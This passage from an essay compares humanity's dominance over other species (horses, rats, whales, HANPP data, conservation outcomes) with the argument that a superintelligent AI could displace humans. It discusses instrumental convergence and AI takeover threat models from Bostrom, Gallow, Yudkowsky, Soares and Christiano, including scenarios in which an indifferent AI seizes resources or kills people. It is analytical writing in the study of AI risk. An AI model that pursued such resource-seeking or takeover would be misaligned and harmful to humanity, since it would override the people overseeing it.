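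Dogs' brains may also have shrunk long after people and wolves began to associate. Cucchi, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, found no reduction in possible early dogs from the last ice age, but a 46% reduction in dogs from about 5,000 years ago. Even if researchers have overstated some of these reductions, domestic animals became far more numerous than their wild ancestors without having larger brains.

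### What happened to American horses

A domesticated species can also decline quickly once people stop needing it. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. Tractors did farm work faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that for some jobs they cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules.

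Farmers reduced their herds partly by breeding fewer foals. *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013) reproduces a farm magazine's warning that about 15% of the animals needed to be under two years old to maintain the supply. Only about 9% of those on farms were under three.

The decline in farm horses and mules sped up, from 44% over the two decades to 1940 to 46% in the following decade and 57% in the eight years after that. Slaughter contributed to the decline. About 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected plants to become animal food, compared with 49% in 1956. Most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats, which people still wanted.

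*Mule South to Tractor South* (Ellenberg, 2007) describes a common belief that mules would long remain part of farming in the American South, but their numbers plummeted after the Second World War. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point in the number of American horses, mules and donkeys to the 1970s, followed by a slow recovery. Most of the horses are now kept for riding and sport. Working animals declined because people had found a cheaper way to do the work, even though the animals were as strong and as clever in 1958 as in 1920.

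### Mice, sparrows, pigeons and rats

House mice lived alongside people before farming began. In 2017 Lior Weissbrod and colleagues studied fossil mouse teeth from the Levant and found that house mice became common about 15,000 years ago, when hunter-gatherers started to stay in one place for long periods. The mice had a steady supply of stored and spilled food. When people later moved about more, a wild relative of the house mouse became more common again.

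Some commensal species have adapted genetically to this way of life. In 2018 Mark Ravinet and colleagues compared house sparrows with a closely related population that does not live alongside people. House sparrows showed signs of selection on genes linked to skull shape and to digesting starch, which may help them eat grain. City pigeons descend largely from escaped domestic pigeons. They nest on ledges much as their ancestors nested on cliffs, and they feed their chicks a rich secretion from the throat, so they can breed in any season when the adults find enough food.

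Both fast breeding and cognition seem to help animals live in towns. In 2019 Luca Santini and colleagues found that city mammals had larger litters than other mammals across the groups they studied, while brain size was linked to city living in only some of those groups. In 2020 Ferran Sayol and colleagues found that some birds that tolerate cities have large brains, as crows do, while others have small brains but breed many times over their lives, as pigeons do. Fast breeding alone is not enough, since most of the roughly 2,500 rodent species breed quickly and only a few live in buildings.

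Rats benefit from both learning and natural selection. They usually nibble a new food and avoid it if they fall ill, and they also prefer foods that they have smelled on other rats' breath. These habits protect them from poisons that act quickly. Around 1950, pest controllers began to use warfarin, which kills only after several days, so rats rarely connect the illness with the bait. Within about a decade, rats on some Scottish farms were resistant. A few rats carried mutations that made warfarin less effective, and their descendants replaced the rats it killed.

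### Why some removals fail and others succeed

Suppose that a city block has enough food and shelter for 100 rats, and that the population grows at a rate of 0.4 a month when there are few of them, slowing as it nears the limit. Poison that kills 90 rats leaves 10, and the block is back to 90 after

ln(81) / 0.4 ≈ 11 months

Halving the food and shelter would instead keep the population at about 50. In Baltimore in the 1940s, David Davis and his colleagues found that rats refilled poisoned blocks, while better sanitation reduced their numbers for longer. To eliminate the rats in this example by killing them, people would have to remove more than a third of the survivors every month, reach the last few and stop others from moving in. Cities can rarely do this, because rats live in sewers and private buildings and keep arriving from nearby.

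The same conditions were missing in Western Australia in 1932, when about 20,000 emus were damaging wheat fields. The government sent soldiers with two machine guns, but the birds scattered in small groups that were hard to hit. The soldiers claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, or about 5% of the emus. Protecting the wheat did not require exterminating the species. Bounties worked better, and farmers claimed them on more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. In the nineteenth century, hunters and settlers had wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, where the birds had less room to escape. The mainland birds survived mainly because they were fast, numerous and spread over a huge area, so the soldiers' failure is weak evidence about the birds' intelligence.

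Rats are also easier to remove from islands, because the sea keeps others out. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait over the parts of South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, where rats lived. Glaciers separated these areas, so the team could clear them one at a time, and by 2018 surveys found no rats. In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands, of which 88% had succeeded. An attempt can fail if only a few animals survive. On Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, mice reappeared within months of a bait drop in 2021.

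People have also eliminated a virus worldwide. Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s. Animals that recovered were immune for life and did not go on carrying the virus, and one vaccine protected against every strain. If each infected animal would pass the virus to four others in a herd with no immunity, vaccinating three-quarters of the herd is enough to make the outbreak shrink:

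1 − 1/4 = 75%

A rinderpest vaccine that stayed effective for weeks without refrigeration let herders and local vaccinators immunize cattle in remote areas. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the virus eradicated in 2011. Although viruses can evolve far faster than rats, rinderpest never evolved to evade the vaccine, and it could not survive for long outside its hosts.

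### Which kinds of dominance these species have

Livestock are dominant in abundance, and they also take a large share of energy. In 2008 Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated that 58% of the plant matter people used in 2000 went to feed livestock, while 12% fed people directly. Cattle also displace wild grazers, but mostly where people have cleared and fenced the land and killed the predators. Cattle have no control over which species persist, including their own.

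Commensal species are dominant mainly in number and range. Our World in Data, which counts rats and mice with pets, estimates the rodents' combined weight at roughly 0.2 million tonnes, about a tenth of that of cats. Even if the real figure is ten times as high, humans outweigh these rodents by about 200 to one. Rats that arrived on ships have nevertheless helped to wipe out dozens of island bird species by eating their eggs and chicks.

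Unlike cattle, rats can persist where people don't want them, but commensal species still depend on human habits. In 1921 the ornithologist W. H. Bergtold linked a decline in Denver's house sparrows to cars replacing horses. The sparrows had fed on grain that the horses spilled.

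## How people with different goals displace other species

Few wild species can live on human farms and waste as rats and sparrows do. Most decline when people take over the land or water they live in, even when those people have nothing against them. People have done this for very different reasons. In the 1630s Charles I and a group of investors set out to drain the Fens, a marsh in eastern England, because farmland was more profitable. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to grow cotton. The sea shrank and became so salty that its native fish disappeared.

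The pessimistic reading of such cases is that other species lose out no matter what humans want. Farmers wanted food or an income, builders wanted houses, traders wanted ports, and rulers wanted taxes and armies. Few of them wanted to dominate nature, and many were rivals. But every project needed land, water or energy, and the species that already depended on them lost out. On this reading, replacing one common human goal with another would have made little difference, because people pursuing the new goal would have needed much the same resources. Only a goal that directly concerned the other species could have protected them.

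Two senses of dominance matter here: the share of energy that a species takes, and its power to decide which other species persist.

### A common means to different ends

The pessimistic reading is a case of instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls a means convergent if it would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. His list includes survival, better technology and resources. He also gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do, but which avoids trouble that would interfere with almost anything else a person wants.

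Bostrom observes that people gather far more resources than their bodies need. They use some of the extra for comfort and much of it to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Perhaps less often, they want resources for altruistic projects or for expensive aims that have nothing to do with other people.

He also says an agent may have little reason to gather resources if it has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. This fits the human record fairly well. A band of foragers could do little with a thousand hectares of grassland except hunt on it, though hunting alone probably wiped out many of the largest mammals. A farmer with a plough and a railway nearby could grow crops on the same land and sell them to buy whatever they wanted.

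Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky apply this lesson to AI. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare agents with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligent AI to threaten people through indifference, even if it has no wish to harm them.

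### People's share of plant growth

Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) measures how much plant energy people keep from other species. Suppose a plot of forest would grow 100 tonnes of plant matter a year. A farmer replaces the forest with wheat, which grows 70 tonnes a year, and harvests 50. HANPP is then 80 tonnes a year, the 30 that no longer grow plus the 50 harvested, which leaves 20 for other species.

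Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* that HANPP rose from 13% of potential plant growth in 1910 to 25% in 2005. In absolute terms, it rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, though uncertainty about harvests and soil damage means the increase could be anywhere from 99% to 129%. Farming accounted for 84–86% of the total throughout.

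Countries whose governments had opposed goals took similar shares of potential plant growth, measured as human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). In the Western industrial countries, HANPP rose from 18% to 23% in the 1980s and then levelled off. In the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, it mostly followed the same path until 1990, then fell to 16% when communist agriculture collapsed. Even a goal meant to protect the planet could raise HANPP. Krausmann and colleagues project that it will reach 27–29% in 2050 if past trends continue, but 44% if countries also replace fossil fuels with very large amounts of plant-based fuel.

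A newer estimate covers 1992 to 2020. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, combined satellite maps with farming and forestry statistics, and put HANPP in 2020 at 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or 19% of potential growth:

| Land use in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Plant growth appropriated (billion tonnes of carbon) | Share of the human total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
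| Cropland | 15.7 | 5.9 | 50% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 3.4 | 29% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 1.6 | 14% |
| Towns and roads | 1.6 | 0.7 | 6% |

The two teams used different models of natural vegetation and different calculations, so the drop from 25% to 19% does not show that people now take less. The Arcadia Foundation's summary of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives a third figure, 30%. That figure comes from research that compares human use with pre-industrial plant growth, which *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts at about 55 billion tonnes. Matej's 11.7 billion tonnes is 21% of that, so the different baseline explains little of the gap between 19% and 30%. Most of the gap must come from how the researchers count what people take.

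The way people increase their share has also changed. *Land use intensification increasingly drives the spatiotemporal patterns* (2022) found that, over the century to 2010, expanding onto new land contributed less and less to the increase, except in the tropics, and more intensive use of land already in use became the main cause.

### Side effects, harvests and pests

HANPP shows how much energy people leave for other species, but not why a particular species declines. In 2022 Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues combined studies comparing the causes of recent biodiversity loss. Changes in the use of land and sea were the largest cause, followed by direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, and then pollution. In the oceans, direct exploitation and climate change were the largest causes.

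Counts of threatened species can rank the causes differently. In 2016 Sean Maxwell and colleagues examined 8,688 species that the Red List classed as threatened or near-threatened, and found that overexploitation affected 72% of them and farming 62%. But their count of overexploitation includes logging, which also harms birds and insects that loggers aren't trying to harvest. Céline Bellard and colleagues found that the most common recorded cause of vertebrate extinctions since 1500 was introduced species, such as the rats that people accidentally carried to islands.

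Most habitat loss, pollution and accidental introductions are side effects of people pursuing other goals. People hunt, fish and control pests deliberately, but rarely out of malice. They have mostly killed animals because the animals were useful to them or seemed to be threats, and Bostrom warns that humans would likewise be physical resources to an AI and might be threats to it. Whalers wanted sperm whales for their oil. The Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators, between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Deliberate killing also has side effects, such as vaquitas drowning in nets set for other animals.

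People have often displaced other species out of indifference, but not always. Tasmanian farmers were hostile to thylacines because they wanted to protect their sheep. People can also destroy a species they care about if they misjudge its numbers or cannot agree to stop harvesting it. Fishing towns in Newfoundland depended on northern cod and badly wanted it to last, but boats took so many that Canada had to close the fishery in 1992. Officials had overestimated the stock, and a crew that held back would mostly have left more fish for other crews.

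### How the Xerces blue died out

The Xerces blue was a small butterfly that lived only on the sand dunes of the San Francisco peninsula. Its caterpillars ate a few low plants of the pea family that grow in loose sand. As the city spread west in the nineteenth century, builders levelled some dunes for houses, and city gardeners planted grasses and trees on others to hold the sand in place for Golden Gate Park. In 1875 the naturalist Hans Hermann Behr complained that the butterfly's former habitat had become building lots overrun by chickens and hogs.

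Behr thought the butterfly had already disappeared from the area, but it survived on dunes further out, including some on an army base. Houses covered most of the remaining dunes in the following decades, and the last recorded sightings were in the early 1940s. By then the butterflies were confined to a few small patches, where a bad season could kill them all. Ants tended the caterpillars, and some biologists suspect that Argentine ants hastened the butterfly's extinction by driving out the native ants. Collectors caught some butterflies, but probably made little difference.

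Builders, gardeners and soldiers wanted the dunes for different things, and none of them wanted the butterfly gone. The dunes covered only a few tens of square kilometres, a negligible part of the world's plant growth, so a loss like this one would barely change HANPP. This is only one case, and it is a clear one because the butterfly's habitat was so small, whereas species with large ranges usually decline for several reasons at once.

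### Shared needs, plants and restraint

One objection is that the goals in these examples were less varied than they look. Communists, capitalists and monks all need food, and farming takes most of the plant growth that people appropriate. Between 1910 and 2005 the world economy grew more than 17-fold, but the plant matter that people harvested rose almost exactly in step with population. If land were useful for nearly every goal, people should have each taken more of it as they grew richer and could afford to pursue more goals.

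Harvest per person stayed steady, however, while its uses changed in opposite directions. People ate more and used more timber for building and paper, but they burned less wood because they switched to coal, oil and gas. Tractors also freed land by replacing horses and oxen, whose feed had taken 15–20% of farmland and plant harvest in Austria before 1950. People met many of their new wants with fossil fuels instead of plants.

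People with the same needs can also take different amounts of land. HANPP per person was 5.8 tonnes of carbon a year in Latin America in 2005 and 1.3 tonnes in Asia, although people need about the same amount of food in both. Latin America ate and exported more, and raised much of its beef on poor pasture cleared from forest. Farming dominates the figures everywhere because people need food, but HANPP per person also depends on tastes, trade and yields.

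A different objection is that organisms can displace others without having goals in Bostrom's sense. Trees shade out their neighbours, and Argentine ants drive native ants out of whole districts. Natural selection can produce organisms that take resources without reasoning about means and ends, so human expansion is not by itself evidence that such reasoning leads to taking resources. The objection doesn't weaken the claim about indifference, since a tree that shades out a seedling has no malice either.

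Some societies have also limited what they took. On Tikopia, a small Pacific island, people got rid of all their pigs around 1600, apparently because the pigs damaged gardens and ate food people needed. This is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, because an agent with lasting goals has reason to save resources for later, and the islanders' restraint did not benefit the pigs. Modern efforts to protect wildlife are a better counterexample, because they show that some people want to limit what they take for the sake of other species.

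### Gallow's doubts about the thesis

Even if people with different goals did converge on land and energy, Bostrom's general thesis that agents with a wide range of goals would likely pursue the same resources could be false. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that resources would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

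Gallow tests the second claim on an imaginary agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Every possible outcome w has a desirability D(w), which Gallow treats as if someone had drawn it at random. He expects no outcome to be better than any other, considers a value above the average as likely as one equally far below it, and assumes that one outcome's value tells us nothing about another's. If act A leads to outcome w with probability A(w), and act B does so with probability B(w), Sia prefers A when

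Σ [A(w) − B(w)] × D(w) > 0

The probabilities for each act add up to one, so the average desirability cancels out when A and B are compared. The remaining difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia has a 50% chance of preferring A to B, whether A means seizing land or leaving it alone.

With three or more options, Gallow finds some biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that one act has a guaranteed outcome, two others each have two equally likely outcomes, and no two outcomes are the same. If the desirability of outcomes follows a bell curve, the guaranteed act is Sia's favourite about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. This is because the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, and an average is less often extremely good than a single outcome.

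Sia also tends to preserve its own desires and to choose acts that leave more choices for later. In a game that offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day if each prize is equally likely to be its favourite. Gallow thinks this falls far short of showing that building such an agent would probably lead to catastrophe. A bias towards further choices is not a bias towards staying alive, since a game of Russian roulette also leaves more choices for later if every survivor is offered another round.

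A reader of Gallow's draft replied that Gallow should ask whether all the plans that include gathering resources, taken together, are more likely to contain the best plan, instead of comparing two acts at a time. For example, suppose that a person is equally likely to prefer any of ten projects, which agrees with Gallow's result. If eight of them, including a farm, a palace, a railway and a monastery, need land, there is an 80% chance that the person's favourite needs land.

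Gallow answered that two biases oppose each other. More plans begin by gathering power, but their results are less predictable, which makes each of them less likely to be chosen. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the more realistic setting the reader proposed.

The reader seems to be right about groups of plans, and the bias towards further choices that Gallow describes supports this. Gallow is right that the answer depends on the decision, because the example would have the opposite result if only two of the ten projects needed land. In human history, the answer depends on how many goals land could serve at a given time, which depended on technology. This matches Bostrom's condition that gathering resources is useful only to agents that can use them. But human goals aren't drawn at random, so Gallow's results are far more relevant to the general thesis than to what happened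 to the Fens.

### Telling convergence from appetite

The human record fits two explanations. People may take resources because resources serve almost any goal, or because they inherited appetites for food, comfort and status that helped their ancestors. The two explanations predict different behavior when people's goals don't align with those appetites.

The Cistercian monks, whose order began in France in 1098, sought poverty in remote places and had no heirs or property of their own. Within about two centuries their abbeys held great estates, and Fountains Abbey in Yorkshire kept more than 10,000 sheep. Some abbeys cleared villages to make room for their farms. This supports the idea that people with different goals come to seek the same resources, because monks who wanted to pray and build churches ended up wanting land as barons did. The case is not conclusive, since abbots could still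 enjoy comfort and rank, and their critics accused them of greed.

Another difference is whether wants level off. Appetite for food has a limit, and harvest per person stayed nearly constant over the twentieth century, seemingly because people had met that need. If convergence is at work, people should keep taking more of whatever resource serves most goals, as long as it stays cheap. Energy use per person is a better test of this, and the evidence so far is mixed. Energy use per person rose steeply in South Korea but has fallen in the United States since the 1970s.

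Organisations with a goal they can finish may be the best test of the explanations. If an organisation closes or shrinks once it has achieved its purpose, survival was only a means. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began in 1938 to fight polio. After a vaccine had largely eliminated the disease in the United States, the charity took up birth defects instead of closing. Bostrom's thesis predicts that an agent will usually protect its goals and try to survive in order to achieve them. An organisation that changes its goal in order to survive looks more like people protecting their jobs and standing, as the inherited appetite explanation predicts. A survey of many such organisations, comparing those whose staff had a lot to lose with those run by volunteers, would show which pattern is more common.

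## Conservation and restraint toward other species

People sometimes leave land, water or animals alone for the sake of another species, which no other dominant organism is known to do. Optimists take this as evidence that a dominant species can limit itself. The evidence is stronger for some animals than others, depending partly on how much people had to give up.

### Whaling and the recovery of whales

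Whalers killed about three million whales in less than 200 years, according to WWF's *International commercial whaling ban at 40*. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says the killing peaked in the 1960s, when whalers killed roughly 700,000. Whaling nations had founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to manage the hunt, but it allowed unsustainable catches for decades.

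In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026) reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland opposed the ban and are the only countries to have hunted whales commercially since the late 1980s. The IWC cannot force countries to comply. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters, but has stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

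Some whales have recovered far better than others. The humpback figures below come from Discover Wildlife's *Comeback for humpback whales* and the rest from the IWC:

| Population | Before whaling | Latest estimate | Share of original number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humpbacks, western South Atlantic | 27,000 | 25,000 | 93% |
| Southern right whales | 70,000–100,000 | 14,000 (2009) | 14–20% |
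| Antarctic blue whales | 200,000–300,000 | just over 2,000 (surveys from the 1990s and early 2000s) | about 1% |

Humpbacks off eastern Australia have done even better, rising from just over 100 in 1963 to about 50,000, according to WWF. That is about 10% growth a year, within the 7–12% that the IWC reports for southern humpbacks. The moratorium cannot have started this recovery, because bans on hunting humpbacks took effect there in 1963 and worldwide in 1966. It probably helped by keeping whalers from returning once there were enough whales to hunt. Even at 7% a year, 2,000 blue whales would need about 70 years to reach 250,000.

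Ending the hunt has not been enough for every whale species. Whalers agreed to spare right whales in the 1930s, yet the IWC put the western North Atlantic population below 400 in 2019. Fishing ropes and ships now kill these whales. The IWC estimates that fishing gear kills more than 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises a year, nearly all caught unintentionally.

### Protected areas and animal law

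In 2024 the United Nations Environment Programme counted 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters, and 8.4% of the sea, as protected or conserved. Governments have agreed to raise both to 30% by 2030. A treaty that came into force in January 2026 also lets them create protected areas on the high seas, which no country owns.

These percentages overstate what people have given up. Many marine reserves allow industrial fishing, and strict protection covers only about 3% of the sea. On land, Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that most countries' protected areas tend to be in high, steep and remote places, where few people would have farmed anyway.

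Endangered-species laws can stop large projects to protect a single species. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, on which the government had spent more than $100 million, because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about 8 centimetres long. The court held that Congress had meant to protect species whatever the cost. Congress exempted the dam the next year, but the fish survived in rivers where biologists had moved it and in others where they later found it.

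Animal welfare law protects individual animals, mostly those that people own. Since 2012 the European Union has banned the barren cages that gave each laying hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Farmers may still use larger cages that give each hen 750. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to cages, but it missed the deadline. People have generally accepted rules that slightly raise the price of eggs more readily than rules that would leave them with fewer eggs.

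### How much conservation achieves

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a species without help, so Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, asked experts to estimate it. They searched the Red List for species that had fallen below 250 adults at some point since 1993, still faced threats and had received help. After specialists checked the list, 60 candidates remained. Panels of 28 people for birds and 26 for mammals then estimated, separately and anonymously, the chance that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. The panelists discussed the results and could revise their estimates.

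The team counted an extinction as prevented if the median estimate was at least 90% (for the low count) or above 50% (for the high count), and added nine species that had survived only in captivity at some point in the period. This gave 21–32 birds and 7–16 mammals, or 28–48 species in total. Fifteen birds and mammals did die out, or probably did, in the same period, so without conservation the losses would have been

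(15 + 28)/15 ≈ 2.9 to (15 + 48)/15 = 4.2 times as great

The panellists were all co-authors of the study, and many work in conservation, so they may have been inclined to credit conservation. On the other hand, the team assumed that conservation had saved none of the species left off the list. A "prevented" extinction means only that the species still existed in 2020. The mammals on the list include the vaquita, a porpoise that is still close to extinction.

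*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) combined 186 studies, containing 665 trials, that measured wildlife over time both with and without some form of protection. In two-thirds of cases, conservation improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. Controlling invasive species, restoring habitat and protecting areas all had large effects. Some attempts backfired. In Australian marine reserves, for example, seahorses became scarcer because their predators, such as octopuses, became more common (Good Good Good, *New study*).

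A slower decline is a modest standard for success, since a population that falls by 20% instead of 50% meets it. The trials may also be unrepresentative, because researchers can only analyse projects that someone monitored. But the result is better evidence than a list of recoveries, which would leave out failures.

### Slower extinctions and shrinking populations

*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. Among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates, recorded extinctions peaked about a century ago and have fallen since. Most of the lost species lived on islands, where the usual cause was animals that people had brought, such as rats and goats. Most threatened species today live on continents and are losing their habitat, so Saban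 and Wiens warn against using past extinctions to predict either a rise or a fall in future ones.

Wiens partly credits conservation for the slowdown. Another likely cause is that rats and goats have already reached most of the islands where they could do harm, and the most vulnerable island species are gone. That part of the slowdown would have happened without any restraint.

Recorded extinctions also leave out most small animals. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, note that the Red List has assessed species in only 3% of arthropod genera. Biologists also tend to wait decades before declaring a species extinct, which makes recent decades look better than they were. When Wiens and Saban added 37 "possibly extinct" genera to account for this delay, the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s were still the worst decades, but some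 decades since the 1960s also looked relatively bad.

The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* puts recent extinction rates at 100 or more times those before humans, so the rate could have fallen from its peak and still be very high. It also describes extinction as accelerating over the last few centuries, which fits the rise to about 1900 but not Saban and Wiens's figures for the decades since.

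Meanwhile, many populations keep shrinking. The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London maintains, fell by 73% between 1970 and 2020. The index averages the proportional changes in monitored vertebrate populations, so it does not mean that 73% of animals have gone. Suppose that one population falls from 100 to 10 and another from 10,000 to 9,900. The geometric average of the two ratios is

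√(0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The index would show a 69% fall, although the total number of animals fell by only 2%.

There can be fewer extinctions even as populations shrink, because a species is extinct only when its last member dies. If 1,000 species each start with a million animals and shrink by 3% a year, each will have lost 78% of its members after 50 years, but none will be extinct. At that rate, they would all disappear after about 450 years. Similarly, the total weight of whales and other marine mammals has fallen 70% since 1850, but only about 2% of marine mammal species have died out, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

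Conservation adds to the difference between the two measures, because it concentrates on species that are nearly gone. Only 27 California condors were left in 1987, when biologists caught the last wild ones to breed them in captivity. There are now more than 500, over half of them in the wild. Few people make a comparable effort for a common bird whose numbers have halved.

### What makes people hold back

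Restraint becomes easier as people depend less on a resource. Mongabay notes that whaling was already declining in the 1970s because whales had become scarce and consumers' tastes had changed, so most countries lost little by voting for the ban. But substitutes alone did not protect whales. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s, but whalers later found new customers among makers of soap and margarine, and faster ships then let them kill more whales than ever.

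Campaigns and sympathy for whales also helped bring about the ban. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released a best-selling record of humpback songs, and environmental groups soon made whales their best-known cause. Several countries with no whaling industry then joined the IWC, and the ban passed by 25 votes to 7 in 1982. The United States also threatened to cut whaling countries' access to its fishing grounds. The ban was therefore partly imposed on whalers by people who did not hunt whales.

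Wealth helps pay for rangers and research, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for conservation. In 2017 Peter Lindsey and colleagues ranked countries by their efforts to conserve large animals, considering the land they set aside and their spending relative to national income. Botswana, Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe ranked highest. Rich countries also move some of the damage abroad. Manfred Lenzen and colleagues estimated in 2012 that international trade caused about 30% of threats to species, many of them from producing goods such as coffee and timber for wealthier buyers.

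Restraint does not seem to grow with individual intelligence. The people who banned whaling were hardly more intelligent than their grandparents, who had hunted blue whales almost to extinction. Knowledge changed much more between those generations, and people must notice a species' decline before they can deliberately save it. Yet the International Whaling Commission kept setting catches too high despite scientific advice that stocks were falling. Knowledge made a difference mainly once people who cared about whales had enough votes on the commission.

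People give up a small but not negligible amount to protect other species. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and others, estimated that the world spent $124–143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019, about 0.15% of the world economy. Some of that money protects things that people use, such as clean water. The report also estimated that farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm biodiversity were two to four times as large.

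### Yudkowsky and Soares on selective conservation

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that a powerful AI would preserve humans much as humans preserve nature. They mainly object that an AI would end up with strange desires of its own. They add that even a humanlike wish to preserve nature would protect humans poorly, because people favour the parts of nature that appeal to them. Pandas attract enormous support, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little public attention.

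The St Helena earwig is a fair example. The frogs are a weaker one because they vanished in the 1980s, probably from a fungal disease that biologists did not identify until the late 1990s. The snail darter and the condor, a bald vulture, show that people sometimes pay to save animals few would call cute. But the pair are right that concern for nature is mixed with other values. They point out that many people would gladly change screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals, so that the flies caused less pain. An AI with a similar mixture of values might keep humans but remove something it disliked about them, such as loneliness or music.

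### Whether slight concern would be enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky rejects the argument that AIs would leave Earth alone because space has so much more to offer. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would cost it the fraction of sunlight that Earth intercepts. With Earth's radius R and its distance from the Sun d, that is

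πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who could use it, and that an AI likewise would not give up even a tiny share of its income for a goal it did not have.

He doesn't expect trade to save people either. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, does not guarantee that a worker produces enough to pay for food. When horses lost their jobs, many went to slaughter. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses survive because some people like them.

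The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a completely indifferent AI would be deadly, but doubts that AIs would be that indifferent. The forum question *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* quotes him as finding it "pretty plausible" that AI would be somewhat nice. He measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want, and thinks humans would use well over a millionth. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what reaches Earth, so an AI with that much kindness could easily let Earth keep its sunlight.

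Christiano gives several reasons to expect AIs to be a little kind. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have some kindness. A small amount uses so few resources that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. AIs also learn from text by people who value kindness, and developers reward them for acting kindly. He thinks the single example of humans should leave people unsure whether other minds would be kind, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat human kindness as the product of many accidents of evolution that machine learning would not repeat. Christiano replies that if many separate accidents each made humans kinder, other minds would probably have some accidents with the same effect.

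Soares doubts that humans are kind in the required sense. He thinks that people given the chance to help an alien species would try to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. An AI could likewise care about people in a way that ruined them, for instance by granting careless wishes. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the book's website, argues that most slightly humanlike preferences would not lead to a slightly nice future. Christiano replies that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and stop if the person hates the idea. During the exchange, Soares moved a little towards thinking that an AI might keep humans alive and alter them.

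Conservation gives some support to Christiano's argument. People spend about 1,500 times the one-millionth share of resources in his argument on protecting nature, and they have kept condors and rhinos alive with little to gain from it. Conservation also supports Soares's argument, because people who protect a species seldom consider what its members want. The condors, for example, would presumably have avoided capture if they could.

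Many people want to save the vaquita, and compensating the fishers would cost a trivial share of the world's income. But gillnets still kill vaquitas because illegal fishing pays well and Mexico has failed to stop it. A single AI in control of everything would not have this coordination problem, but several competing AIs might. Christiano includes such failures, along with war and rapid industrialisation, among the reasons an AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

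## What the comparison with other species shows about AI

Christiano and Soares disagree about how an AI would treat people once it was in control. The second species argument is about whether greater intelligence would give an AI control in the first place. Evidence from other species is much more relevant to some of the argument's premises than to others.

### The premises one at a time

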